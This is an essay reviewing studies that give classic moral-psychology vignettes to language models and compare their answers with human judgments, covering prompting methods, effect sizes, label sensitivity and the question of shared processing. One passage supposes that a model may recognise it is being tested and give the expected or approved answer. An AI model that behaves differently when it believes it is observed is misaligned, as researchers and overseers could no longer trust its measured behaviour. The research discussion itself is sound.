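# What Human-like Moral Psychology Effects in Language Models Reveal About Model Cognition

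## The human moral effects and how a language model is tested for them

Moral psychology is the study of how people arrive at moral judgments. Much of it relies on vignettes, short stories that participants read and judge, with one detail varied between conditions. If judgments shift when the detail changes, the detail matters to people, even if they wouldn't mention it when asked for their reasons. Psychologists have found a number of such shifts. Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, so they can answer the same kinds of questions in words. Researchers have given models many of the classic vignettes, and the models' answers often shift in the same direction as people's. Researchers disagree about what this resemblance reveals about the models.

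### Good and bad side effects

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company's board. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants the profit. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed (or helped) the environment intentionally. In the harm version, 82% said yes, compared with 23% in the help version.

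The chairman knows as much and cares as little in both versions, so the difference seems to come from whether the side effect is bad or good. People call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful, a pattern psychologists call the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill without caring whether this moves the soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both stories, people gave the harmful agent a good deal of blame (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and the helpful agent little praise (1.4). *The Knobe Effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with other stories, in other cultures and at other ages. Knobe and his critics Adams and Steadman agree on the data but disagree about whether the harm changes what people count as intentional or only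 when they are willing to use the word.

### Acting and not acting

John West is the best player at his tennis club, and he has reached the final against Ivan Lendl, a professional. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing to Lendl. In the other, Lendl orders it unprompted and John doesn't warn him. In both endings, John hopes Lendl will get a stomach ache, and he does.

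Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to rate John's morality in each ending, from 0 (not immoral at all) down to −100. They found that 65% rated every ending in which John stays silent as less bad than every ending in which he speaks up, and only one student did the reverse. This is called omission bias, which means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Another of their experiments tested the case where not acting carries the greater risk. Participants chose for a patient whose infection carried a 20% risk of brain damage, while the treatment carried a 15% risk. In 13% of the comparisons, participants rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the researchers swapped the risks, only 2% favoured the more dangerous treatment.

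John may seem to want the harm more when he speaks up than when he stays silent. So Spranca and colleagues rewrote the endings so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Almost everyone then agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Of the 35 participants who saw the intentions as equal in this story or a companion story, 12 still judged the action worse, and none judged the omission worse. The effect was smaller than before, but the rewritten version also left out the outcome and asked for the judgment differently, so the drop has several possible causes. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, reproduced the original finding. Psychologists disagree about what causes the effect. Cushman and Young (2011) trace it mainly to a prior judgment that people who act cause more of the harm, while *The omission strategy*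 separates what people choose from how they judge others and uses the judgments to explain the choices.

### What the agent meant and what happened

In one story from Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008), Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied three facts independently: whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether the hand gets burned. This gave eight versions of the story, and Cushman did the same with seven other stories, set in places such as a carnival and a dentist's office. One group of participants rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7, and another rated how much blame she deserved.

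Ratings of wrongness depended almost entirely on Jenny's mental state. Her belief accounted for 62% of the variability, her desire for 21% and the outcome for only 3%. For blame, the outcome's share rose to 22%. These percentages are shares of the variation between average ratings for different versions of a story, so they exclude differences between participants. Wrongness and blame differed most clearly in attempted and accidental harms. In an attempted harm, Jenny wants and expects her partner's hand to burn, but her partner happens to let go. In an accidental harm, she neither wants nor expects the burn, but it happens anyway. The absence of a burn in the attempted harm reduced blame more than it reduced wrongness, and the burn in the accidental harm raised blame more than it raised wrongness. A person or a language model can therefore give quite different answers about the same story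 depending on whether the question uses the word "wrong" or "blame".

Cushman proposed that two processes compete here. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other they start from an action and consider the actor's state of mind. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental States*, raise another possibility, that a bad outcome leads people to infer that the actor had a worse state of mind.

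### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) reported that most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) found that 89% of visitors to a website judged it permissible to divert a train, and 11% judged it permissible to push the man.

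Greene's group generalised from this pair to a distinction between "personal" and "impersonal" dilemmas. A dilemma was personal if the action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group by some means other than deflecting an existing threat. The distinction was a guess that they expected to replace, and in 2009 they largely did. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) compared four versions of the footbridge story. Participants disapproved of pushing the man with a pole about as much as pushing him with bare hands. They disapproved less of dropping him through a trap door with a switch, whether the switch was next to him or far away. Disapproval depended on whether the force that hit the victim came from the agent's own muscles, which the group named personal force. In a further experiment, personal force lowered approval only when the agent used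 it intentionally, as a step toward the goal.

Hauser and colleagues tested a rival explanation, the principle of double effect, which permits a harm foreseen as a side effect but forbids the same harm as a means. They used a pair of stories that differ only in this respect. The harm was judged permissible by 72% of participants when it was a side effect and by 56% when it was a means. That gap is real but much smaller than the gap between 89% and 11% for the famous pair, so the famous pair must differ in several ways at once. Researchers still dispute which of those differences matter and how much emotion contributes to the judgments. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) conceded that the reaction-time evidence for emotion in the 2001 paper was an artefact, but defended the theory on other grounds.

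Most of Hauser's participants could not give a justification that accounted for their own pattern of answers, which illustrates why psychologists use vignettes.

### How a model becomes a participant

To run one of these studies on a language model, a researcher puts the vignette and the question into a prompt, the text the model responds to. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 psychology studies this way on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their prompt told the model to answer with a single capital letter, gave the survey question, then repeated the formatting rules as a checklist. They discarded any reply that contained something other than one of the offered options. Rating scales work the same way, with a number instead of a letter. Each run has no record of the others, so one can use the "harm" story and another the "help"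 story, just as different people heard different stories in the park.

Repeating the identical prompt can give different answers, because a model does not compute one answer. It computes a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to them. The formula for the probability of token *i* with score *z* is

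pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

where T is the temperature, a number the researcher sets. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, and nothing else is in the running. At a temperature of 1 the model will answer "yes" about 73% of the time. At 0.2 it will do so more than 99% of the time, and at 2 about 62% of the time. The model and the question are the same throughout.

The spread in a model's answers depends partly on its sampling temperature. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested four chat models of that year and chose the temperatures after a small number of trial runs: 0.85 for two of them, 0.95 for another, and 1.2 for GPT-4, whose answers hardly varied at the default of 1. They note that a given temperature does not seem to have the same effect in different models. No temperature guarantees that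 the spread of a model's answers will match the spread of human answers.

I think 100 samples from one model differ in an important way from answers by 100 people, although Almeida and colleagues suggest treating the samples as akin to answers from people in a single population. The 23% of Knobe's readers who said that the chairman helped intentionally are particular people, who differ from the rest in what they believe, how they read the story or what they take "intentionally" to mean. A model's runs all come from one set of probabilities, even if 23% of them give that same answer. If the true chance of a "yes" is 70%, 100 runs will estimate it to within about 5 percentage points either way, and 10,000 runs to within about half a point.

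 More runs pin down one fact about one model and one prompt, and give no information about anyone else.

In an extreme case, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer every time, or nearly so, in six of the 14 studies, each of which Park and colleagues ran about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. They called this the "correct answer" effect, and the six included Knobe's study and the trolley pair. In people, both of these effects are large and stable. *Many labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 psychology findings with samples totalling 15,305 participants, got a Cohen's d of 1.75 for Knobe's effect and 1.35 for the trolley effect, by Park and colleagues' tabulation. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, so it is undefined when there is no spread and can become enormous when there is very little. A difference of one scale point gives a d of 0.67 if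 the spread is 1.5 points and a d of 10 if the spread is 0.1. A huge effect size from a model may therefore reflect the uniformity of its answers more than how far the story moved them.

A model that gives the same answer on nearly every run may also change that answer when the question is presented differently. On a question about political identity, 99.6% of the GPT-3.5 runs chose "conservative". When the researchers reversed the order of the options, 99.3% chose "liberal". A thousand runs of either version alone would have looked like overwhelming evidence of a stable answer. A careful study therefore samples different wordings, orders, stories and models, because the variation that matters is between these. Cushman's analysis of the human data used each story's average rating as its unit, which suits models better than counting each run as a person.

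### Where a model's answers come from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to answer questions; given the chairman story, it may continue with an answer, another paragraph of the story or the next item of a questionnaire. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and on human or AI preferences between answers. Almeida and colleagues report that Meta pretrained Llama 2 Chat on 2 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on 27,540 sample questions and answers, and then on human feedback. For Claude 2.1, Anthropic added a step in which the model criticised and revised its own answers against a written list of principles. Either stage could shape an assistant's moral judgments, so comparing a base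 model with its assistant version can help to separate their effects.

Another problem is contamination, which means that a model's training data includes a test item or its published results. The chairman story has been in print since 2003, and other papers reprint it word for word, often with the 82% result a few lines below. The trolley stories are older and better known. A model that has seen both a story and the usual verdict on it can repeat the verdict without judging the story. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because companies disclose little about their training data. OpenAI, for example, said only that it trained GPT-4 on public and licensed material.

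The usual remedy is to give an unpublished vignette to both the model and a new group of people, since nobody knows in advance how people will judge it. For example, a beekeeper plans to move her hives to a new valley because the honey will sell for a better price. Her assistant tells her that the move will also drive out the valley's wild bumblebees or, in the other version, bring them back. She says she doesn't care about bumblebees and moves the hives. The researcher then asks whether she intentionally caused the effect on the bumblebees.

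### Three readings of a match

On the shared-processing reading, the model computes moral judgments the way people do, at some stated level of description. The beekeeper story should then produce the same gap between harm and help in the model as in the fresh human group. Changes to the story that widen or close the gap in people should do the same in the model, however unfamiliar the setting.

On the text-statistics reading, the model reproduces regularities in what people have written without the process that produced them. The gap should then depend on how closely the story resembles familiar text. It should be strong for a story about a careless boss and a damaged landscape, and weaker or odd when the wording and situation are less familiar, even where people's own judgments hold steady.

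On the test-response reading, the model recognises that it is in an experiment, or which answer is socially approved, and responds accordingly. The beekeeper story is new but still looks like a psychology questionnaire, so the model should give the expected or approved answer. The gap should shrink or change when the same facts appear in an ordinary request, such as a user asking for help with a letter of complaint to the beekeeper.

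## Which effects language models reproduce, and how closely

Each of the three readings explains a match between models and people, so it matters how close the match is. A model's answers can shift in the same direction as people's but by a different amount. A model can also reproduce one effect well and show the reverse of another.

### Eight experiments on the models of 2023

Almeida and colleagues repeated eight published experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The developers have long since replaced all four models, but the study tested several moral effects with one procedure. The researchers collected 100 responses from each model for most of the experiments and 200 for the one on consent. Each model had a standing instruction to reply with a number and no explanation, but some wrote paragraphs anyway. Llama 2 gave no usable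 answers in the experiment on deception, and Gemini Pro gave only 28 in one of the two experiments on hindsight.

For Knobe's chairman story, each model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, then answered whether he had acted intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered "yes" in every run of the harm version and "no" in every run of the help version, while Llama 2 gave mixed answers. Cramér's V measures how strongly the answer depends on the version of the story, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It was 1.00 for the first three models and 0.39 for Llama 2. In Knobe's original study, 82% of people said the chairman acted intentionally in the harm version and 23% said so in the help version, which gives a V of about 0.59. The effect was therefore weaker in Llama 2 than in people, and stronger in the other three models.

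GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave the chairman more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did. Claude 2.1 rated his praise at exactly 3 out of 6 in every run, and its gap between blame and praise was much smaller than the human one, even though it showed the largest possible effect on the story's other question.

### Where the human pattern is more complicated

The side-effect effect is a single contrast between two versions of a story. Some of the other experiments are harder for models to match because people's answers depend on several factors at once.

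In one of the deception stories, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that he has just died in an accident. Most people say that lying is permissible if the doctor does it so that she can die in peace, but forbidden if he does it because he is too busy to comfort her. In another version, a woman is recovering from a heart attack and any upset would kill her, so her sister hides the news that the son has broken his leg. Most people call that lie obligatory. Across nine such versions, GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96 and Gemini Pro's at 0.82. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run for six of the nine, while 10% to 40% of people departed from the expected answer on each version. GPT-4 was also less willing than people to call a lie obligatory, which Almeida and colleagues suggest might result from deliberate steering by OpenAI.

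The experiment on rules asked whether someone had broken a rule when they violated its wording, its purpose, or both. The purpose was morally good in some versions and bad in others. Law students in Ireland were much more likely to say that someone had broken the rule if that person had violated a good purpose, but violating a bad purpose made almost no difference. All four models reproduced this pattern. GPT-4's average answers correlated with the students' at 0.92, and the spread of the models' answers was close to the spread of the students' answers, which was unusual.

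The human participants had also rated whether the character did a bad thing. In the original study, controlling for those ratings removed the difference between good and bad purposes, which suggests that personal disapproval was driving it. The difference remained in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Only Gemini Pro showed the full human pattern, although its overall correlation with people was lower (0.62).

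Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that a bad outcome was more foreseeable once you know that it happened. For example, if two equally drunk friends drive home, people judge the one who hits a pedestrian more harshly than the one who gets home safely. In an experiment of this kind, each person read a story with either a good or a bad ending, then rated how probable the bad outcome had been, how reckless and negligent the character was, and how much blame and punishment the character deserved. The largest difference in people's ratings between the good and bad endings had a Cohen's d of 0.83, while the differences for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97.

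When people see both endings side by side, most of these gaps become small, though blame and punishment still differ. GPT-4 closely matched this pattern. Its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the endings, while its ratings of blame and punishment still did. Claude 2.1's gaps for recklessness and negligence shrank but stayed large, and its gap for blame grew. Most of Llama 2's gaps grew. I think this test is more informative than the one-ending version because it shows whether a model's effect changes when the human effect does.

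The models did worst on consent. In these stories, a person agrees to a medical procedure, to sex or to a police search of their home. People rated the validity of the consent at 5.98 on average when the person thought the decision through, 6.38 when the person could have but didn't, and 4.78 when the person was incapable of doing so. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all rated the consent as less valid when the person didn't think it through. None of their averages correlated significantly with people's.

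The psychologists who designed the consent experiment note that philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists generally require an autonomous decision before they count consent as valid. The models' answers are closer to this expert view than to lay judgments, perhaps because text about consent mostly states the expert view and rarely the lay intuition. This explanation would favour the text-statistics reading, but the experiment did not test it. An eighth experiment, on judgments of causation, also gave mixed results.

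### Unanimous answers and the order of the options

Before the unanimous answers of 2023, Park and colleagues got nearly unanimous answers from GPT-3.5 on the same chairman story. Their version, taken from the Many Labs 2 replication, asked for a rating of blame or praise on a seven-point scale. GPT-3.5 chose "a lot of blame" in all 520 runs of the harm version and "a lot of praise" in 516 of the 520 runs of the help version. In Many Labs 2, 49% of people chose the highest degree of blame. GPT-3.5's answers varied so little that Park and colleagues could not run their planned statistical test.

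When they listed the options in reverse, GPT-3.5 still chose the highest degree of blame in 94% of runs of the harm version, but in 96% of runs of the help version it now chose "no praise". The model nearly always chose the last option on the praise scale, whichever way the scale ran. With the original order, GPT-3.5 had praised the helpful chairman as much as it blamed the harmful one, unlike people, but reversing the options produced the human asymmetry in an extreme form. As with the question about political identity, the results from either order alone would have looked conclusive.

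GPT-3.5's answers to the trolley stories were steadier. No runs approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, and fewer than 1% did when the options were reversed. There was also no approval when the prompt described the model as a person with a random age, religion, race and education. Only 36% of runs approved of diverting the trolley, compared with 89% of the visitors to Hauser's website. Like people, GPT-3.5 approved of diverting the trolley more often than pushing the man, but most runs disapproved of both.

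Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, tested ChatGPT 4 and Claude Sonnet on 12 dilemmas that Iranian participants had answered in earlier studies. Both models chose to sacrifice one person for the greater good in some stories and refused in others. The paper also cites earlier work in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people do, which is hard to separate from a general tendency to answer "no".

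### Counting across 156 experiments

A few moral vignettes can't show how typical these results are. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 vignette experiments from psychology and management journals on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. For each experiment, they collected as many responses from each model as the original study had participants. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

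A main effect is the difference that one factor makes on its own, such as harm versus help. An interaction occurs when the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor, such as a rule's purpose mattering only when it is a good one. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a wider gap for 133 published findings about the effects of media, with 76% of main effects and 27% of interactions reproduced.

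Interactions are also harder than main effects to replicate in people, so the gap is not unique to models. But it matters a good deal in moral psychology, where competing theories often agree on the main effect and disagree about what should enlarge or remove it. Greene, for example, found that personal force lowered approval only when the agent used it intentionally.

Cui and colleagues also found that the models magnified effects. They converted every effect to a correlation *r* between the condition and the response, then to Fisher's *z*:

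z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The effect sizes here are on a scale that is close to *r* when *r* is small and grows faster as *r* approaches 1. The average was about 0.27 in the human studies, 0.52 for GPT-4, 0.63 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.86 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In GPT-4, the differences between averages were 147% larger than in people, and the standard deviations were 45% smaller. If both changes applied to a single experiment, its Cohen's d would be about 4.5 times as large. The larger differences alone would multiply it by about 2.5, and the smaller spread alone by about 1.8. The smaller spread therefore explains only part of the magnification, because changing the story also shifted GPT-4's average answers more than people's.

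Results depend on sampling temperature too. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, ran 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies on GPT-4o and three smaller open models at several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures they found 12 effect sizes above 4, and one of 21.6, whereas no human effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. Temperature also changed which effects GPT-4o reproduced. Among the usable studies whose effects had replicated in people, it reproduced 38% at a temperature of 0.1, 57% at 0.5 and 33% at 1. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few studies, but a single temperature is clearly a poor basis for describing a model's behavior.

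Cui and colleagues also looked at effects that had not been significant in people, and found that models produced significant main effects in 68% to 83% of these cases. The researchers suggest that models may detect subtle effects that noise hides in human data, or may produce false positives. Another possible explanation is that almost any change of wording slightly shifts the probabilities of a model's answers, and when the answers barely vary, a small shift is enough to be statistically significant.

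Their data are somewhat reassuring about contamination, since success rates did not differ significantly between older and newer studies, free and paywalled articles, or highly and rarely cited ones. But this evidence is indirect, and the experiments dated from 2015 or later, so few of them have probably been reprinted as widely as the chairman or trolley scenarios.

The subject matter made a difference for some models. GPT-4 reproduced 42% of the main effects involving race, compared with 77% of the others, and it also did worse on those involving gender. The detailed results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that rates were also lower for ethics. Claude's rate was 77% for studies involving ethics and 83% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance, and ethics did not predict GPT-4's success either.

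### Why a high correlation can hide a difference in size

Researchers often summarise the match between models and people with a correlation between their average answers in each condition. This correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. Suppose people's average ratings for three versions of a story are 3, 4 and 5. A model that gives 3.9, 4 and 4.1 has a correlation of 1 with people, and so does a model that gives 1, 4 and 7. In general, if the model's average is *a* plus *b* times the human average, the correlation is 1 for any positive *b*, even though *b* is the factor by which the model shrinks or magnifies the effect.

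Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found this in newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In their story, a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the main comparison, all five models' ratings of the physician's moral character correlated with people's at 0.90 or more. But reporting the fraud raised people's ratings by 1.23 points on a six-point scale, while the increase in the models' ratings ranged from 0.62 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to 2.61 for gpt-oss-120b. Those increases are half and more than double the human effect, a difference the correlations barely reflect.

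Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the physician who stayed silent and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08). Wu and Dreher warn that a correlation over only four averages is weak evidence of a match. They also found larger disagreements about the physician's motives.

Correlations can also mislead when they mix several questions. In the hindsight experiment with both endings, Llama 2's 12 averages, from six questions and two endings, correlated with people's at 0.82, although most of its effects grew where people's shrank. A model can correlate highly with people by giving high numbers on the same questions they do, without reacting to the ending as they do.

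### Changing the labels changes the answers

The order of the options affected one of GPT-3.5's two answers about the chairman. Some models' answers depend more on the options' labels than on their content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that gave models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had reported that most models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. He also reported differences from people, such as most models preferring to spare less fit people.

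Oh and Demberg reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" and changed nothing else. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences, so they checked how Takemoto's program had generated the dilemmas and found that it had distributed the options unevenly between the labels. For example, the option that spared more people was Case 1 about three times as often as it was Case 2, and the same was true of the options that spared pets, the elderly and men. A model that answered "Case 1" every time would therefore seem to prefer sparing all of these groups.

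Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and tried 16 variants of the prompt on four open models. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 13% of dilemmas, and the others did so in about 1% or fewer. They also tested dilemmas that differed in a single respect, counting an answer as changed if it differed anywhere among three versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's answers changed in 70% of the dilemmas about gender, close to the 75% expected from random guessing between two answers, but in only 22% of those about the number of lives and 16% of those about humans and pets.

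This undermines most of Takemoto's comparisons between models and people, especially on age, status, fitness and gender. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives hold up better, at least in the largest open model. Experiments that compare two versions of a story with the same question and options are less affected, because a fixed preference for one label would push the answers to both versions the same way. It could hide a gap between them but not easily create one. Park's chairman item is an exception, because one version asked about blame and the other about praise, and the order of the options changed only the answers about praise. Almeida and colleagues reversed the options for a question about political identity, where it made no difference, but they report no such check on the side-effect question.

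| Effect | Models | Same direction as people? | Same size as people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects: intentional or not (Almeida and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 | Yes | No. Smaller in Llama 2 and larger in the others |
| Side effects: blame and praise (Park and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | Only with the options reversed | No. Near-unanimous answers in either order |
| Switch and footbridge (Park and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | Yes | No. A gap of 36 points, against 78 in Hauser's sample |
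| Deception (Almeida and colleagues) | GPT-4, Gemini Pro | Yes | Roughly, but with less variation |
| Breaking a rule's good or bad purpose (Almeida and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 | Yes | Closest in GPT-4 |
| Hindsight, one ending shown (Almeida and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 | Yes | No. Much larger |
| Shrinking of hindsight when both endings are shown (Almeida and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 | GPT-4 yes, Claude 2.1 partly, Llama 2 mostly no | No. Gaps in Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 stayed large |
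| Consent without reflection (Almeida and colleagues) | GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 | No | No |
| Character of a whistleblower (Wu and Dreher) | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, though Llama 3.1 8B lost one contrast | From half to about twice the human size |
| Sparing humans over pets, and more lives over fewer (Oh and Demberg) | Llama 3.1 70B | Yes, in most wordings | Unclear, since the answers vary with the prompt |
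| Main effects in 156 experiments (Cui and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 | 73% to 81% reproduced | No. About two to three times larger |
| Interactions in 156 experiments (Cui and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 | 46% to 63% reproduced | Hard to compare |

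## The view that models share human moral processing

People who think that models share human moral processing can accept that the match is uneven, because the view has a modest and a strong version. The modest version says that a model has learned the same input–output function as people, so it gives the judgments people would give over some range of stories. The strong version says that it also reaches those judgments by the same steps. For example, one person might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both methods give 5,050 and agree on every other sum of this kind, but adding one at a time takes longer for longer lists and leaves more room for mistakes.

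Most defenders make the modest claim or something close to it. Dillion and colleagues (2023) suggested that language models could stand in for people in some studies of moral judgment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur to predict people's choices in experiments, but left turning it into a theory of cognition to future research. *Language models and psychological sciences* goes further, crediting language models with the potential to explain a very wide range of cognitive processes. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue only that learning to predict text can produce real cognition and that it is premature to rule out understanding in models.

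### What a model gains by predicting verdicts

The main argument for shared processing starts from pretraining. At each position in a text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Training changes the model so as to reduce the average loss, which has two parts:

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here *p* stands for the real frequencies of the possible next tokens and *q* for the model's probabilities. The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

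The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some of the text describes what someone did and then gives the writer's moral verdict.
2. The verdicts depend on the descriptions in a regular way. Writers react to whether the person foresaw the harm, for example, or caused it.
3. A model can therefore lower its loss by tracking the details that writers react to.
4. Nearly every description is new in some respect, so a store of remembered verdicts won't be enough.
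5. Across many new cases, the model does best if it learns the function that takes the writers from descriptions to verdicts.

Knobe's chairman story shows roughly how large the gain is. Suppose the text consisted of answers like his participants', half about the harm version (82% "yes") and half about the help version (23% "yes"). A model that gave "yes" a probability of 52.5% in both versions would have an average loss of 0.69. A model that gave 82% and 23% would have a loss of 0.51, the lowest possible. A model that gave 99% and 1% would have a loss of 0.95, which is worse than giving 52.5% in both.

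Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for reproducing people's disagreements as well as the effect. The unanimous answers that GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro gave to the chairman question don't fit this very well. Post-training may have made their answers less varied, or published verdicts may be more uniform than the opinions of people surveyed in a park.

The argument has other gaps. The model benefits from learning the function that connects descriptions with what people *write*, which may differ from what they would judge if asked. A model might also get most of that benefit from shortcuts that work on common cases. Even if every step holds, the argument supports only the modest claim. The strong claim also requires that there be only one practical way to compute the function, and the two ways of adding up a list suggest that this is often false.

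Keller and Eisenmann think critics of shared processing sometimes make the opposite mistake, inferring from the simple training objective that the model's internal processing must be simple too. They compare training with evolution, an analogy they take from Hussain and colleagues. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Keller and Eisenmann also cite work by Ameisen and colleagues that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, a short piece of reasoning that nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

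That is a good reply to people who think prediction rules out cognition, but it is much weaker support for *human-like* cognition. Evolution can produce different structures for the same purpose, as it did with the wings of birds and insects.

### Same organisation, different material

Functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind that Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, implies that a model could share a mental process with a person even though it runs on computer chips. Some people think the chips alone rule this out. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, which includes what produces it, what it produces, and how it interacts with other states. John's belief that the salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, for example, may have come from reading a label. It would lead him to warn Lendl if he wanted to protect him, and to keep quiet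 if he wanted to hurt him. Any state that played this role would be the same belief, whether neurons or transistors carried it.

The argument for shared moral processing applies functionalism to moral judgment. If a model's internal states stand in the same causal relations to stories, to verdicts and to one another as a person's states do, then the model is carrying out the same kind of process. Some philosophers reject the functionalist premise, for example because they think moral judgment requires feeling and feeling requires a living body. Those who accept it still have to show that the model's states have these causal relations, which functionalism does not establish.

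Matching verdicts alone can't show that models share human moral processing. A machine that stored the human verdict for every possible story would agree with people perfectly, but nothing in it would play the role of a belief about what a character wanted. Functionalism therefore supports this strong claim only if a model's inner workings correspond to a person's, and it leaves open how closely. A person and a model might both work out whether someone meant harm and then assign blame, while differing in every smaller step. Anyone who makes the strong claim needs to say at what level the steps are the same, and researchers often use David Marr's levels of analysis to do so.

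### GPT-3.5 and 464 moral scenarios

Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios with people's ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.95 that held across ages and genders, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5, but the result helped start the discussion about replacing human participants with language models.

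A correlation of 0.95 is easier to get than it looks when the scenarios include both good and bad deeds. In nine of the 30 scenarios that Schröder and colleagues reused, people's average ratings fall into two clusters, from 2.40 to 3.40 for good deeds such as driving a friend to work and from −3.00 to −2.24 for bad deeds such as copying in an exam. A rater that gave every good deed +1 and every bad deed −1 would correlate with people at 0.99 on these nine. This crude rater would do less well on the full set, which also contains milder cases. Still, much of the 0.95 may reflect the ability to tell good deeds from bad ones, which falls far short of reproducing the effects of small changes to a story.

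Schröder and colleagues altered a few letters or words in each scenario so that its meaning changed a lot. In one scenario, a person cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People no longer objected when someone closed the elevator door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, but the model still rated this negatively (−3.28).

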